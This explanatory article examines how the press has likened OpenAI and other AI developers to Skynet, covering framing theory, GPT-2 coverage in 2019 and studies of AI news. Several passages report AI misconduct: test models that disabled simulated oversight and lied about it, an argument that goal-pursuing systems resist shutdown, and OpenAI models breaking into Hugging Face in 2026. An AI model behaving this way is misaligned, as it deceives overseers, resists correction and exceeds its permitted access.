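# Skynet comparisons in press coverage of OpenAI and other AI developers since 2019

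## OpenAI before 2019, Skynet, and what a news frame is

Skynet is the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. A Skynet comparison is a statement, headline or picture that likens a real AI system, or its maker, to that machine. Since 2019 the press has often used this kind of language about the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The comparison was most explicit in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company and people called the day "Skynet Day".

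On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back the full version for fear that people might misuse it. Twenty-five days later OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money. This turn towards secrecy and profit may have prompted the Skynet comparisons. One way to test that explanation is to check whether reporters were already making such comparisons before 2019.

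### The Terminator story

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a computer network that the US military trusts to run the country's defences. Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators try to switch it off. It decides that all humans, not just the enemy, are a threat and starts a nuclear war that kills most of them. Its machines keep hunting the survivors, who call the day the war began Judgment Day. The Terminator is a robot assassin that Skynet sends back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.

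### What OpenAI promised in 2015

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December of that year. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman, Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and other donors committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

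In the announcement, OpenAI described its research as "free from financial obligations" and said it aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It also said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world.

The second promise encouraged publication without requiring it, and its list of things to publish did not mention trained models. Reporters immediately described it as a firmer commitment. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015) introduced OpenAI as a venture that "vows to make its results public".

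The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of the press release in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* quoted the same phrase at the time. It is unclear why the text now on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely". The word weakens the argument that OpenAI broke its promise by withholding GPT-2, because a promise to distribute AI only as far as was safe left room to hold a model back. The promise about money had no such qualification, so the company formed in 2019 is harder to reconcile with the founding text than the decision to withhold GPT-2 is.

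### Musk's warnings and the first coverage

Musk was already well known for warning about AI. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that in October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. He compared its inventors to the man in the story who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He also called for international regulation. The same year he told CNBC, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." Lucinda Shen quoted that remark in a Fortune article (2017) on Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Musk had said that he wanted to keep AI from "becoming other", and Shen explained "other" as something like Skynet.

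So one of OpenAI's founders had reached for the *Terminator* himself, on television, before OpenAI existed. When it launched, reporters had the material to hand:

- The BBC put Musk's "existential threat" next to a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI might redesign itself and supersede humans. One further sentence noted that other experts thought the risk remote.
- Quartz, in a story that also ran as the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), opened with "The robots are coming" and added that Silicon Valley wanted them on our side.
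- The South China Morning Post's *Tech titans including Tesla's Musk and cofounders of LinkedIn, PayPal pledge US$1 billion* was a sober wire story from Agence France-Presse. The caption under Musk's photograph, however, gave "Terminator-type killer robots" as an example of what worried him.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said that Tesla's growing interest in AI might later create a conflict of interest for him, and that he would continue to donate and advise. Huddleston (2018) began *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* by recalling that people had described Musk as an AI alarmist. A year before GPT-2, a business magazine still used "AI safety group" in a headline as a plain description of OpenAI.

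Fortune (2019) reported that Musk, the biggest initial donor, had cut his commitment in early 2018, and that OpenAI was competing with corporate laboratories that often belonged to companies with cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time. Much later, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI published a more critical account of his exit. By this account, he demanded majority equity and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in autumn 2017, and said in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. The account may be biased because OpenAI was describing its opponent in the dispute, but its claim that Musk created a public benefit corporation in September 2017 should be easy to check. If that is right, the idea of a for-profit OpenAI is well over a year older than GPT-2.

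### What a news frame is

A news frame is the choice of what a report stresses. In the standard account, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", by which he meant more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This selection can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these, and a text need not do all four.

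His own example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. The table sets it beside an invented headline, "Greedy Lab Builds a Skynet It Can't Switch Off: Congress Must Pull the Plug".

| Part of the frame | Cold war news | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Certain foreign events, such as civil wars | A machine that its owners cannot switch off |
| Cause | Communist rebels | The lab that built it |
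| Moral judgement | "Atheistic aggression" | Greed |
| Remedy | US support for the other side | Congress shuts the machine down |

Most of the headline's force comes from the word "Skynet", which makes readers think of self-awareness and nuclear war without anyone having to assert either. Writers can make a point salient by placing it near the top, by repeating it or, as Entman noted, by tying it to a culturally familiar symbol.

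A frame also depends on what it leaves out. The invented headline omits who found that the machine would not switch off, under what conditions, and whether anyone came to harm. If the whole event was a test program ignoring a stop command, the headline "Lab Fixes Fault After Test Program Ignores Stop Command" would cover the same facts, but it would present a fault as the problem and engineers as the remedy, with no villain.

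Wording alone can almost certainly influence people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent. The experimenters then described the same options by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the first programme.

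Entman warned that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to what they read. Studying headlines therefore does not by itself show how they affect readers' opinions.

In the same four-part scheme, the problem in the 2015 launch stories is a future machine that might turn on people, and the remedy is OpenAI. Levy's headline has its founders stopping the computers, and the Quartz opening presents them as the people who will get the robots on our side. The BBC's sentence about sceptical experts hardly changes this framing. As Entman observed, a journalist can include scattered opposing facts without challenging the dominant frame.

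Four stories are too few to show how common *Terminator* imagery was in coverage of OpenAI, but they show that it had appeared more than three years before the 2019 company existed, when OpenAI was a nonprofit promising to share its work. The change of structure therefore cannot have introduced the imagery. These early stories do not rule out that the change moved OpenAI from the table's remedy row to its cause row, but that is a narrower claim than the popular one.

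### Language models, misuse and loss of control

GPT-2 and the models behind ChatGPT are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce and transform text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2's training task as simply "to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". During training, the program guesses the next word in a passage. An algorithm compares the guess with the actual word, then slightly adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called the model weights, to make the right word likelier next time. After enough repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of information about grammar, facts and style. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting the next.

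Developers have since added a lot to this recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two relevant additions. Developers now train the model further by rewarding desirable answers, and they use software to connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. A model connected to tools in this way is called an AI agent. Unlike GPT-2, which could only produce text, an agent can do things on other people's computers.

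Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. A swindler who has a model write ten thousand fraudulent emails is misusing it, and the model is doing what its user asked. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

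People can lose control of an AI system that is neither malicious nor self-aware, for instance because its training went wrong. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. In a more worrying laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled the simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

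A real loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine its operators, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but they used evidence published before December 2025 and so could not consider the break-in of July 2026.

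Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. Keeping model weights private makes it harder for a swindler to use the model, but does not stop a system from misbehaving on its developer's own machines. The two dangers can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, but most cases are clearly one or the other. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over "malicious applications", meaning misuse, whereas Skynet is a story about loss of control.

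### Dates

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, its "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of their investment. The reason that OpenAI (2019) gave was a need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests in OpenAI.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
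- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- 2025: OpenAI restructures. The plan that OpenAI (2025) published in May turns the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its mission as well as its shareholders' interests, and leaves the nonprofit in control.
- April 2026: Anthropic, a rival developer, limits its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.
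- July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

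## What a comparison with Skynet claims, and how often the press makes it

A writer who calls an AI system "Skynet" can be making five claims: the system acts on its own, it has its own goals, it is hostile or at least protects itself, it controls weapons or infrastructure, and nobody can stop it. All five are true of Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Outside the films, each claim is true of something, often something mundane, and a news report with good evidence for one claim can easily leave readers believing all five.

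### Five claims in one word

| Claim | In the films | A real case that falls well short of Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on its own | Skynet starts a nuclear war without an order | A spam filter deletes messages without asking anyone |
| It has goals of its own | It sets out to exterminate humanity | The trained agent that went to the coin's old spot instead of to the coin |
| It is hostile or protects itself | It attacks after its operators try to switch it off | Test models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", that disabled simulated oversight |
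| It controls weapons or infrastructure | It runs the defences of the United States | Software that balances the load on a power grid |
| Nobody can stop it | It has spread to millions of servers | A computer worm that goes on copying itself long after its author has lost interest |

The claim about goals is the most ambiguous. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis on AI in American news, says that a defence company designs Skynet to take human error and slow reactions out of military decisions, and that Skynet later tries to wipe out humanity in order to carry out its original programming. On that reading, Skynet's makers gave it the goal but didn't foresee how it would pursue it. The agent that ignored the moved coin, by contrast, learned a goal that nobody had given it. "It had goals of its own" doesn't distinguish the two cases, although an engineer would look for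 the fault in a different place in each.

A respectable argument connects the claims. A system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The films follow the same logic. If the argument is right, evidence that a system has goals is also weak evidence that it may protect itself. The argument doesn't support much more than that, because a system with a reason to resist shutdown may still be unable to do so, and whether it controls missiles or a power grid depends on what people have connected it to.

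HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), acts on its own, defends itself, runs the ship's life support and kills four astronauts, but the last survivor disconnects it. A comparison with HAL therefore leaves out arguably the most frightening claim in a comparison with Skynet, that nobody can stop the machine.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the CNN headline "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots". General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, had argued for keeping the ethical rules of war in place so that nobody would let loose robots that "we don't know how to control". His remark was about what might happen without those rules. It contained no evidence that such a robot existed, let alone one that resisted its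 operators, but someone who read only the headline could reasonably picture robots that were already loose.

### The machine and its maker

A Skynet comparison can liken a machine to Skynet or its developer to Cyberdyne Systems, the company that makes Skynet in the films. The first is a claim about how the machine behaves, which people can check by testing it or reading its logs. The second is a claim that the company built something it did not understand, perhaps for money or for a military customer, and took too little care. The evidence for this would be contracts, internal messages, safety budgets and staff testimony. Neither kind of evidence settles the other question, because a careless company's product may be harmless and even a careful company may build something unexpectedly harmful.

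Calling a company "Skynet-like" could mean that its machines are dangerous, that its managers are reckless, or that the company itself behaves like Skynet, growing and defending itself while nobody outside can control it. Each accusation needs different evidence, but readers may assume that a critic who has made the case for one has made it for all three.

In practice, people mix up comparisons with Skynet and comparisons with Cyberdyne, the company that builds it in the films. *See Spot save lives*, a study of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots, describes tweets in which people used "Terminator" and "SkyNet" to express suspicion of the firm's connections with the military and with Google, which then owned it. These suspicions were about a company, so they fit Cyberdyne rather than Skynet.

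OpenAI's new company in 2019 could be direct evidence only about the maker, because capping investors' returns doesn't change what a language model does when someone runs it. If the restructuring did lead news stories to present OpenAI as a cause of the danger instead of a remedy, the evidence would be comparisons with Cyberdyne, the company that built Skynet. A rise in talk of self-aware machines would be a poor test of that change.

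### Frankenstein, Pandora's box and killer robots

Researchers who study science news often group several of these images together. The standard list of frames that Obozintsev used has a single entry for "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science". The images share the idea of a creation that escapes its creator, but they point to different problems and culprits.

In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and then abandons it, and the creature turns violent after he and everyone else reject it. Most of the blame falls on the maker, so the image is closer to Cyberdyne than to Skynet. Unlike Skynet, the creature has no arsenal. In the story of Pandora's box, someone opens a container, and what comes out cannot go back in. The story has no rebellious creature. It suits the publication of something that other people may abuse, so it is a much better match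 than Skynet for OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-2, which was concern about misuse.

"Killer robots" usually means autonomous weapons. Imbrie and colleagues define the frame as a future in which such weapons select and attack targets without human supervision. These weapons act on their own, but they need not have their own goals or resist their owners. Many critics object that they may kill exactly the people their owners want dead.

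A reference to "Terminator" may or may not be a Skynet comparison, because the films contain both a robot assassin and Skynet, the network that sends it. Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, describes how American defence officials use the films to talk about weapons. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, uses them to think about military competition with China and Russia. Reynolds points out that such references can encourage people to imagine a world in which the other side has Terminators and their own does not. Used this way, the image is a reason to build such a machine, although people normally make Skynet comparisons to argue against building one.

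Journalists also seem to have focused on the weapon. In Obozintsev's sample, references to the *Terminator* typically appeared in articles about autonomous weapons. A 2016 New York Times article called the debate over how much independence to give such weapons "The Terminator Conundrum". References to HAL appeared in articles about machines that might sound or think like people. A count of the word "Terminator" in newspapers may therefore mostly measure worries about autonomous weapons.

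### Cases that strain the definition

Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other over imaginary books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not correct English, so the bots drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. In July 2017 news sites reported that Facebook had shut down the project because the bots had invented a private language. USC Annenberg's *Rise of the machines* dismisses the coverage as mostly fake news, or at least grossly exaggerated.

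The story supports very little of the five claims. The bots exchanged messages that no person typed, so they acted on their own, but only in the way a spam filter does. The researchers set the bots' goal, and the bots controlled only imaginary hats. The shutdown that made the story famous is the opposite of what happens with Skynet, because the bots stopped when people decided to stop them. Readers could still take it for a narrow escape, perhaps because in the films the attempt to shut Skynet down comes just before the war.

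Whether such a report is a Skynet comparison depends on how it is presented. A headline about Facebook shutting down chatbots with a private language is not one by itself, because it doesn't compare the chatbots to anything. It becomes one if a still of the Terminator's metal skull appears above it. *Rise of the machines* is harder to classify because it opens with the plot of the films but then complains that the press exaggerated. A simple word search would count it along with the coverage it criticizes.

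Pictures of robots on stories about software are harder to judge. A language model has no body, so an editor who needs an illustration may choose a humanoid robot because there is nothing else to photograph. A picture of a white plastic robot holding a tablet misleadingly likens the software to a person, but it has nothing to do with Skynet. A red-eyed metal skeleton is a Skynet comparison whatever the article is about. Sensible readers would disagree about the many pictures of blue-lit faces and glowing eyes that fall between these two.

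Jokes also complicate the count. The Washington Post article "Movie Tips from Your Robot Overlords" celebrated a program that recommends films. "Overlords" implies domination, but the article gave no reason to fear it. A denial, such as "this is not Skynet", doesn't liken the system to anything, but it still makes readers think of Skynet. A quotation, such as Musk's remark about the *Terminator* on CNBC in 2014, should probably count, since readers encounter the image whoever introduced it, but the count should record whether the comparison came from the reporter, a critic or the developer.

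### How much AI news is about danger

Most studies of AI coverage in the decades before 2019 found a positive tone. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

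One concern on the list was loss of control, and Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example. They found only 231 mentions of this concern in thirty years. As a share of AI articles, though, mentions more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, so the worry was growing long before OpenAI took investors' money. The figures are somewhat uncertain because a paragraph counted if just one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on mentions of military uses of AI, about one mark in five was wrong.

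Opgenhaffen and co-authors at KU Leuven compared the New York Times with the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020, classifying articles both by hand and by computer, and also found more optimism than pessimism. A third study, Garvey and Maskal (2020), covered a longer period. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), it applied sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text's wording is, to New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018 and to three months of wider news from 2017 and 2018, and found no negative bias in either. Garvey and Maskal had set out to test the belief that negative coverage full of *Terminator* imagery was to blame for public worries about AI, and their result is decent evidence against the "negative" part. It is weaker evidence about the imagery, since a cheerful article can contain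 a joke about Skynet and a grim one about biased sentencing software may not mention any film.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied six mainstream British outlets. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), it found that companies led the debate about AI, ahead of academic research and political speeches. This made the coverage friendly. The outlets often presented AI as a solution to problems such as cancer, and their journalists rarely asked whether it was one. A later study by Brennen and other colleagues covered thirty years of British and American news. Ryazanov and colleagues report that it found the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts. When so few people get most of the space, a handful who like talking about extinction, or who dislike it, could shift the coverage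 a good deal.

The subject of an article also affects its tone. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* classed 78 newspaper articles on AI in health, or 86.7 per cent of a mostly British sample, as hopeful and only four as negative. The average tone of AI news in a given year therefore depends partly on how many of the stories were about medicine.

Imbrie and colleagues searched more than seven million American news articles from 2012 to 2020, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and checked these for the vocabulary of four frames. The competition frame, in which countries or companies race each other, occurred 1,702 times, and the "Killer Robots" frame occurred 480 times. The share of AI articles using "Killer Robots" peaked in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, and had fallen to 0.2 per cent by 2020, the lowest of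 the four. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles used none of the frames, and many of those were ordinary business reporting.

So there is no sign here that the withholding of GPT-2 and the new company set off a wave of killer-robot stories. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the corpus suggests. The search terms included "slaughterbots", "human control" and "existential risk", so the count combines stories about weapons with stories about extinction. The terms included nothing like "too dangerous to release", so the count could have missed frightening articles about GPT-2.

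The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is better documented. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. A program tagged each sentence about AI with "semantic frames", which are small standard scenes rather than news frames. A *Warning*, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one scene related to danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent after it.

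That is a smaller rise than one might expect. The sites also went from an average of 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it, so the number with some element of danger rose from roughly 50 a month to about 380. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the later figure would still have been nearly 320, which means that most of the increase came from the growth in volume.

AI's part in the danger changed more sharply. Two annotators each read 200 danger-related sentences from either side of the launch. Before it, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the rest it was neutral or was helping against some other threat. Afterwards it was the source in about two-thirds. Much of the change came from fraud and other misuse. Vague threats, such as unexplained "risks of AI", roughly doubled to between 28 and 31 per cent of the danger-related sentences. But mentions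 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, stayed at about 1.9 per cent of articles. It is therefore doubtful that the new alarm was mainly about rebellious machines, although a fair number of the vague sentences could be about them.

Part of the shift may also reflect which outlets were writing, rather than a change in any outlet's views. Some had hardly covered AI before ChatGPT. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles, for example, came from the earlier six months.

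Outside the English-speaking rich countries, and over a longer period, extinction looks like a minority topic. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the harms each article described, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles, or 38 per cent. They sorted the harms into six categories, and existential risk came fifth, ahead only of environmental risk. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could not collect most of the articles they wanted, so the prestige press is probably underrepresented. Hernandes and Corsi found something similar in 3,560 Brazilian articles from July 2023 to February 2024. Work and new products were the main topics, and the worries the articles raised were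 mostly about deepfakes and elections.

These percentages are hard to compare, because each team counted something different:

| Study | News and period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | US articles on AI, 2012–2020 | Vocabulary of "Killer Robots" | 0.4% of articles |
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times, 1986–2016 | Loss of control | Under 3% of paragraphs |
| Obozintsev | Three US newspapers and CNN, 2007–2017 | Pandora's box, Frankenstein or runaway science | 33% of items |
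| Allaham and colleagues | English-language news in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | Any harm from AI | 38% of articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites, six months after ChatGPT | Any scene of danger near a mention of AI | 44.8% of articles |

Someone could quote the bottom row to argue that the press is obsessed with AI danger, or the top row to argue the opposite. The bottom row includes articles in which AI helps to catch a thief, while the top row misses frightening articles that didn't use any of the search terms. For loss of control, the danger Skynet stands for, a few per cent seems the most reasonable guess, at least up to 2016.

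### Who has counted the films

None of the large studies counts references to Skynet or the *Terminator*. Obozintsev counted references to fictional AIs in a small sample, a random tenth of the items published between 2007 and 2017 by the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today and CNN that had "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Nine of the 64 items in the sample, or 14.1 per cent, mentioned a fictional AI. There were four mentions of the *Terminator* films and three of HAL, but she gave no separate figure for Skynet.

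Even if each *Terminator* mention came from a different item, only about 6 per cent of the items would mention it, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15 per cent. Five of the nine items with a film reference also used the Pandora's box frame, so the films did tend to come with alarm. But 43 of the 64 items presented AI as social progress (about two-thirds, although the thesis misprints the figure as 57 per cent). Obozintsev and a second reader mostly agreed about which items used the Pandora's box frame, but she warns that their agreement may have been due more to chance than to a shared judgement.

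*See Spot save lives* reports larger numbers from Twitter. Tweets about robot dogs mentioned the *Terminator* 400 times and *Black Mirror*, a television series with an episode about a murderous robot dog, 1,041 times. Twitter users make jokes that a newspaper would cut, and these robots look like the ones on television, so the figures can't show how often news about chatbots makes such comparisons.

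*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the most recent large study and comes closest to covering the relevant material. It analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and included 57 interviews with AI professionals. The researchers used software that groups words that people use in similar contexts. On Twitter, it grouped "Terminator" with "robocop" and other words about science-fiction films. In the newspapers, it found a group that the researchers labelled "Dystopia", with words such as "dystopian" and "sci-fi". This shows that such language is common enough to form its own topic, but the study does not count comparisons, and its method would put a film review in the same group as a warning about OpenAI.

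Anthis and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the picture of AI as advanced, humanlike science-fiction technology may be one of the most common, though they did not measure this. They trace the picture to films such as *The Terminator*, but it is broader than Skynet, since many humanlike machines in fiction are friendly. One of their interviewees hoped for a future like that of *Star Trek*, in which people are masters of the computer, and contrasted it with *WALL-E*, in which, as he put it, they are slaves to technology.

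No count supports the widespread impression that the press has compared AI developers with Skynet more and more since 2019, though it may be true. A count would not be especially difficult. Researchers could search a news archive for the names of the films in articles about AI, month by month from about 2017. Two people would then read every hit and record whether it is about the machine or its maker, who made the comparison, and whether it was a joke or a denial. They would also have to look at the pictures, which Ryazanov and colleagues left out of their data. The result would need to be a share of AI articles, because the number of those articles grew sixfold around the launch of ChatGPT, and almost any phrase connected with AI would have become more common as a result.

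## "Too dangerous to release": how GPT-2 was reported in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. On 14 February 2019 it published only the smallest, which had 117 million, along with a technical paper and some code for generating text with that model. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI posted samples of GPT-2's output to show what the full model could do. Many reporters reprinted one that began with two sentences, typed in by staff, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the text as a news report in which a fictional biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, explained the discovery. The report described the unicorns as having four horns, and some other samples described fires burning under water. OpenAI needed ten tries to get the unicorn sample,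 and it admitted that even on familiar subjects only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI said it was worried that people might misuse the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). It did not suggest that GPT-2 might act on its own.

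The announcement was also tentative. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It noted that its charter, written nearly a year earlier, had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The announcement does not use the word "dangerous".

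### How an experiment became "too dangerous"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" seems to have come from journalists. Versions of it appeared on the first day, and each outlet changed OpenAI's message a little:

- The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". It became the title of a long discussion among programmers, Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019). The "may" keeps some of OpenAI's doubt, but "say creators" attributes the word "dangerous" to OpenAI.
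- Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", with no "may" and no attribution.
- Forbes restored the attribution and added a compliment. According to Martin, in *New AI Development So Advanced It's Too Dangerous To Release, Says Scientists*, the danger was a sign of how good the research was.
- BGR's *Elon Musk’s AI company created a fake news generator* (2019) had a headline that went on "it's too scared to make public". OpenAI had described a precaution, and BGR made it an emotion.
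- CNN's *This AI is so good at writing* told readers that the creators "won't let you use it", which makes GPT-2 sound like forbidden goods.
- Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* used the sceptical verb "claims", but its headline still ended with "Too Dangerous to Release".
- eTeknix's *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI Program Is ‘Too Dangerous’* put the phrase in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had said it, and reported that the system was too dangerous "to ever be released". OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

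Someone at OpenAI may have used the phrase in an interview, but the staff whom these outlets quoted talked about malicious use and fake news. The Verge still attributed the claim to the company in November, when OpenAI released the full model. Its headline described the model as the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share". Miles Brundage, who worked on AI's social effects at OpenAI, had complained about such attributions in February. "It's important to distinguish what we said from what others said," he told the reporter James Vincent (2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*).

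"Too dangerous to release" is a fair summary when a laboratory holds something back because people might do harm with it. OpenAI's decision was also newsworthy. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described it as the first known case of a major research outfit citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret. But the phrase leaves unclear whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. OpenAI had described misuse, while readers of the headline could just as easily imagine a machine that its owners couldn't stop.

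Two outlets published almost identical text about GPT-2, but their headlines and pictures gave different impressions of it. Futurism ran the original as *Amazing New AI Churns Out "Coherent Paragraphs of Text"*, with a picture supplied by OpenAI and the words "too dangerous to share" in the caption. The World Economic Forum republished it as *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*, moving the danger from the caption to the headline and replacing the picture with a photograph of a humanoid robot. The robot, a French machine that a Californian college had programmed in 2017 to assist its students, had nothing to do with OpenAI. The caption directly beneath it explained that "the algorithm, GPT-2" had trained on 8 million web pages, so a hurried reader could have concluded that the robot was GPT-2. The picture of a friendly robot is not a Skynet comparison, but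 it encouraged readers to imagine a text-generating program as a physical machine.

Elon Musk's name changed the story more than the robot did. BGR, Gizmodo and eTeknix all put him in the headline, although he had left OpenAI's board a year before. Another headline that Vincent quotes credited "Elon Musk's OpenAI" with an AI "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". Gizmodo described the text generator, quoted Musk's remark that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat", and then said OpenAI's researchers appeared to share his concerns about opening a Pandora's box. The researchers were worried about fake news and spam, not the uncontrollable machines Musk had in mind. Someone who read about the two concerns together would reasonably think OpenAI had built an early version of what Musk feared.

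Some outlets focused on disinformation instead. Bloomberg's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) started from Russian disinformation in the 2016 American election, reproduced a sample of GPT-2's writing, and explained in a sentence why OpenAI was withholding the model. Engadget's *AI can write disturbingly believable fake news* (2019) was more excited but kept to the same subject. Both outlets worked from the same announcement as everyone else, so reporters didn't have to write about humanity's survival to cover it.

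### Who mentioned Skynet

References to Skynet are hard to find in this coverage, and there are none in the headlines above. The clearest case in a news report is Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I*, from about May 2019, when a website began to let anyone try a medium-sized GPT-2. Luke Dormehl wrote that thinking of it as "the Skynet of fake news" was "probably going a bit far". The comparison he rejected was about the quantity of fake news, not a machine that attacks people.

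The one straightforward comparison to Skynet came from a Slashdot reader in November 2019. Under *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019), someone joked that GPT-2 had written the news of its own release, and another reader answered, "This is Skynet, I tell you. Guys, I'm getting really scared." On the day of the original announcement, Slashdot's top-rated comments had not mentioned Skynet. Several readers suspected a publicity trick, and one compared OpenAI to a television salesman who says, "We can't sell this in stores; it's too effective!"

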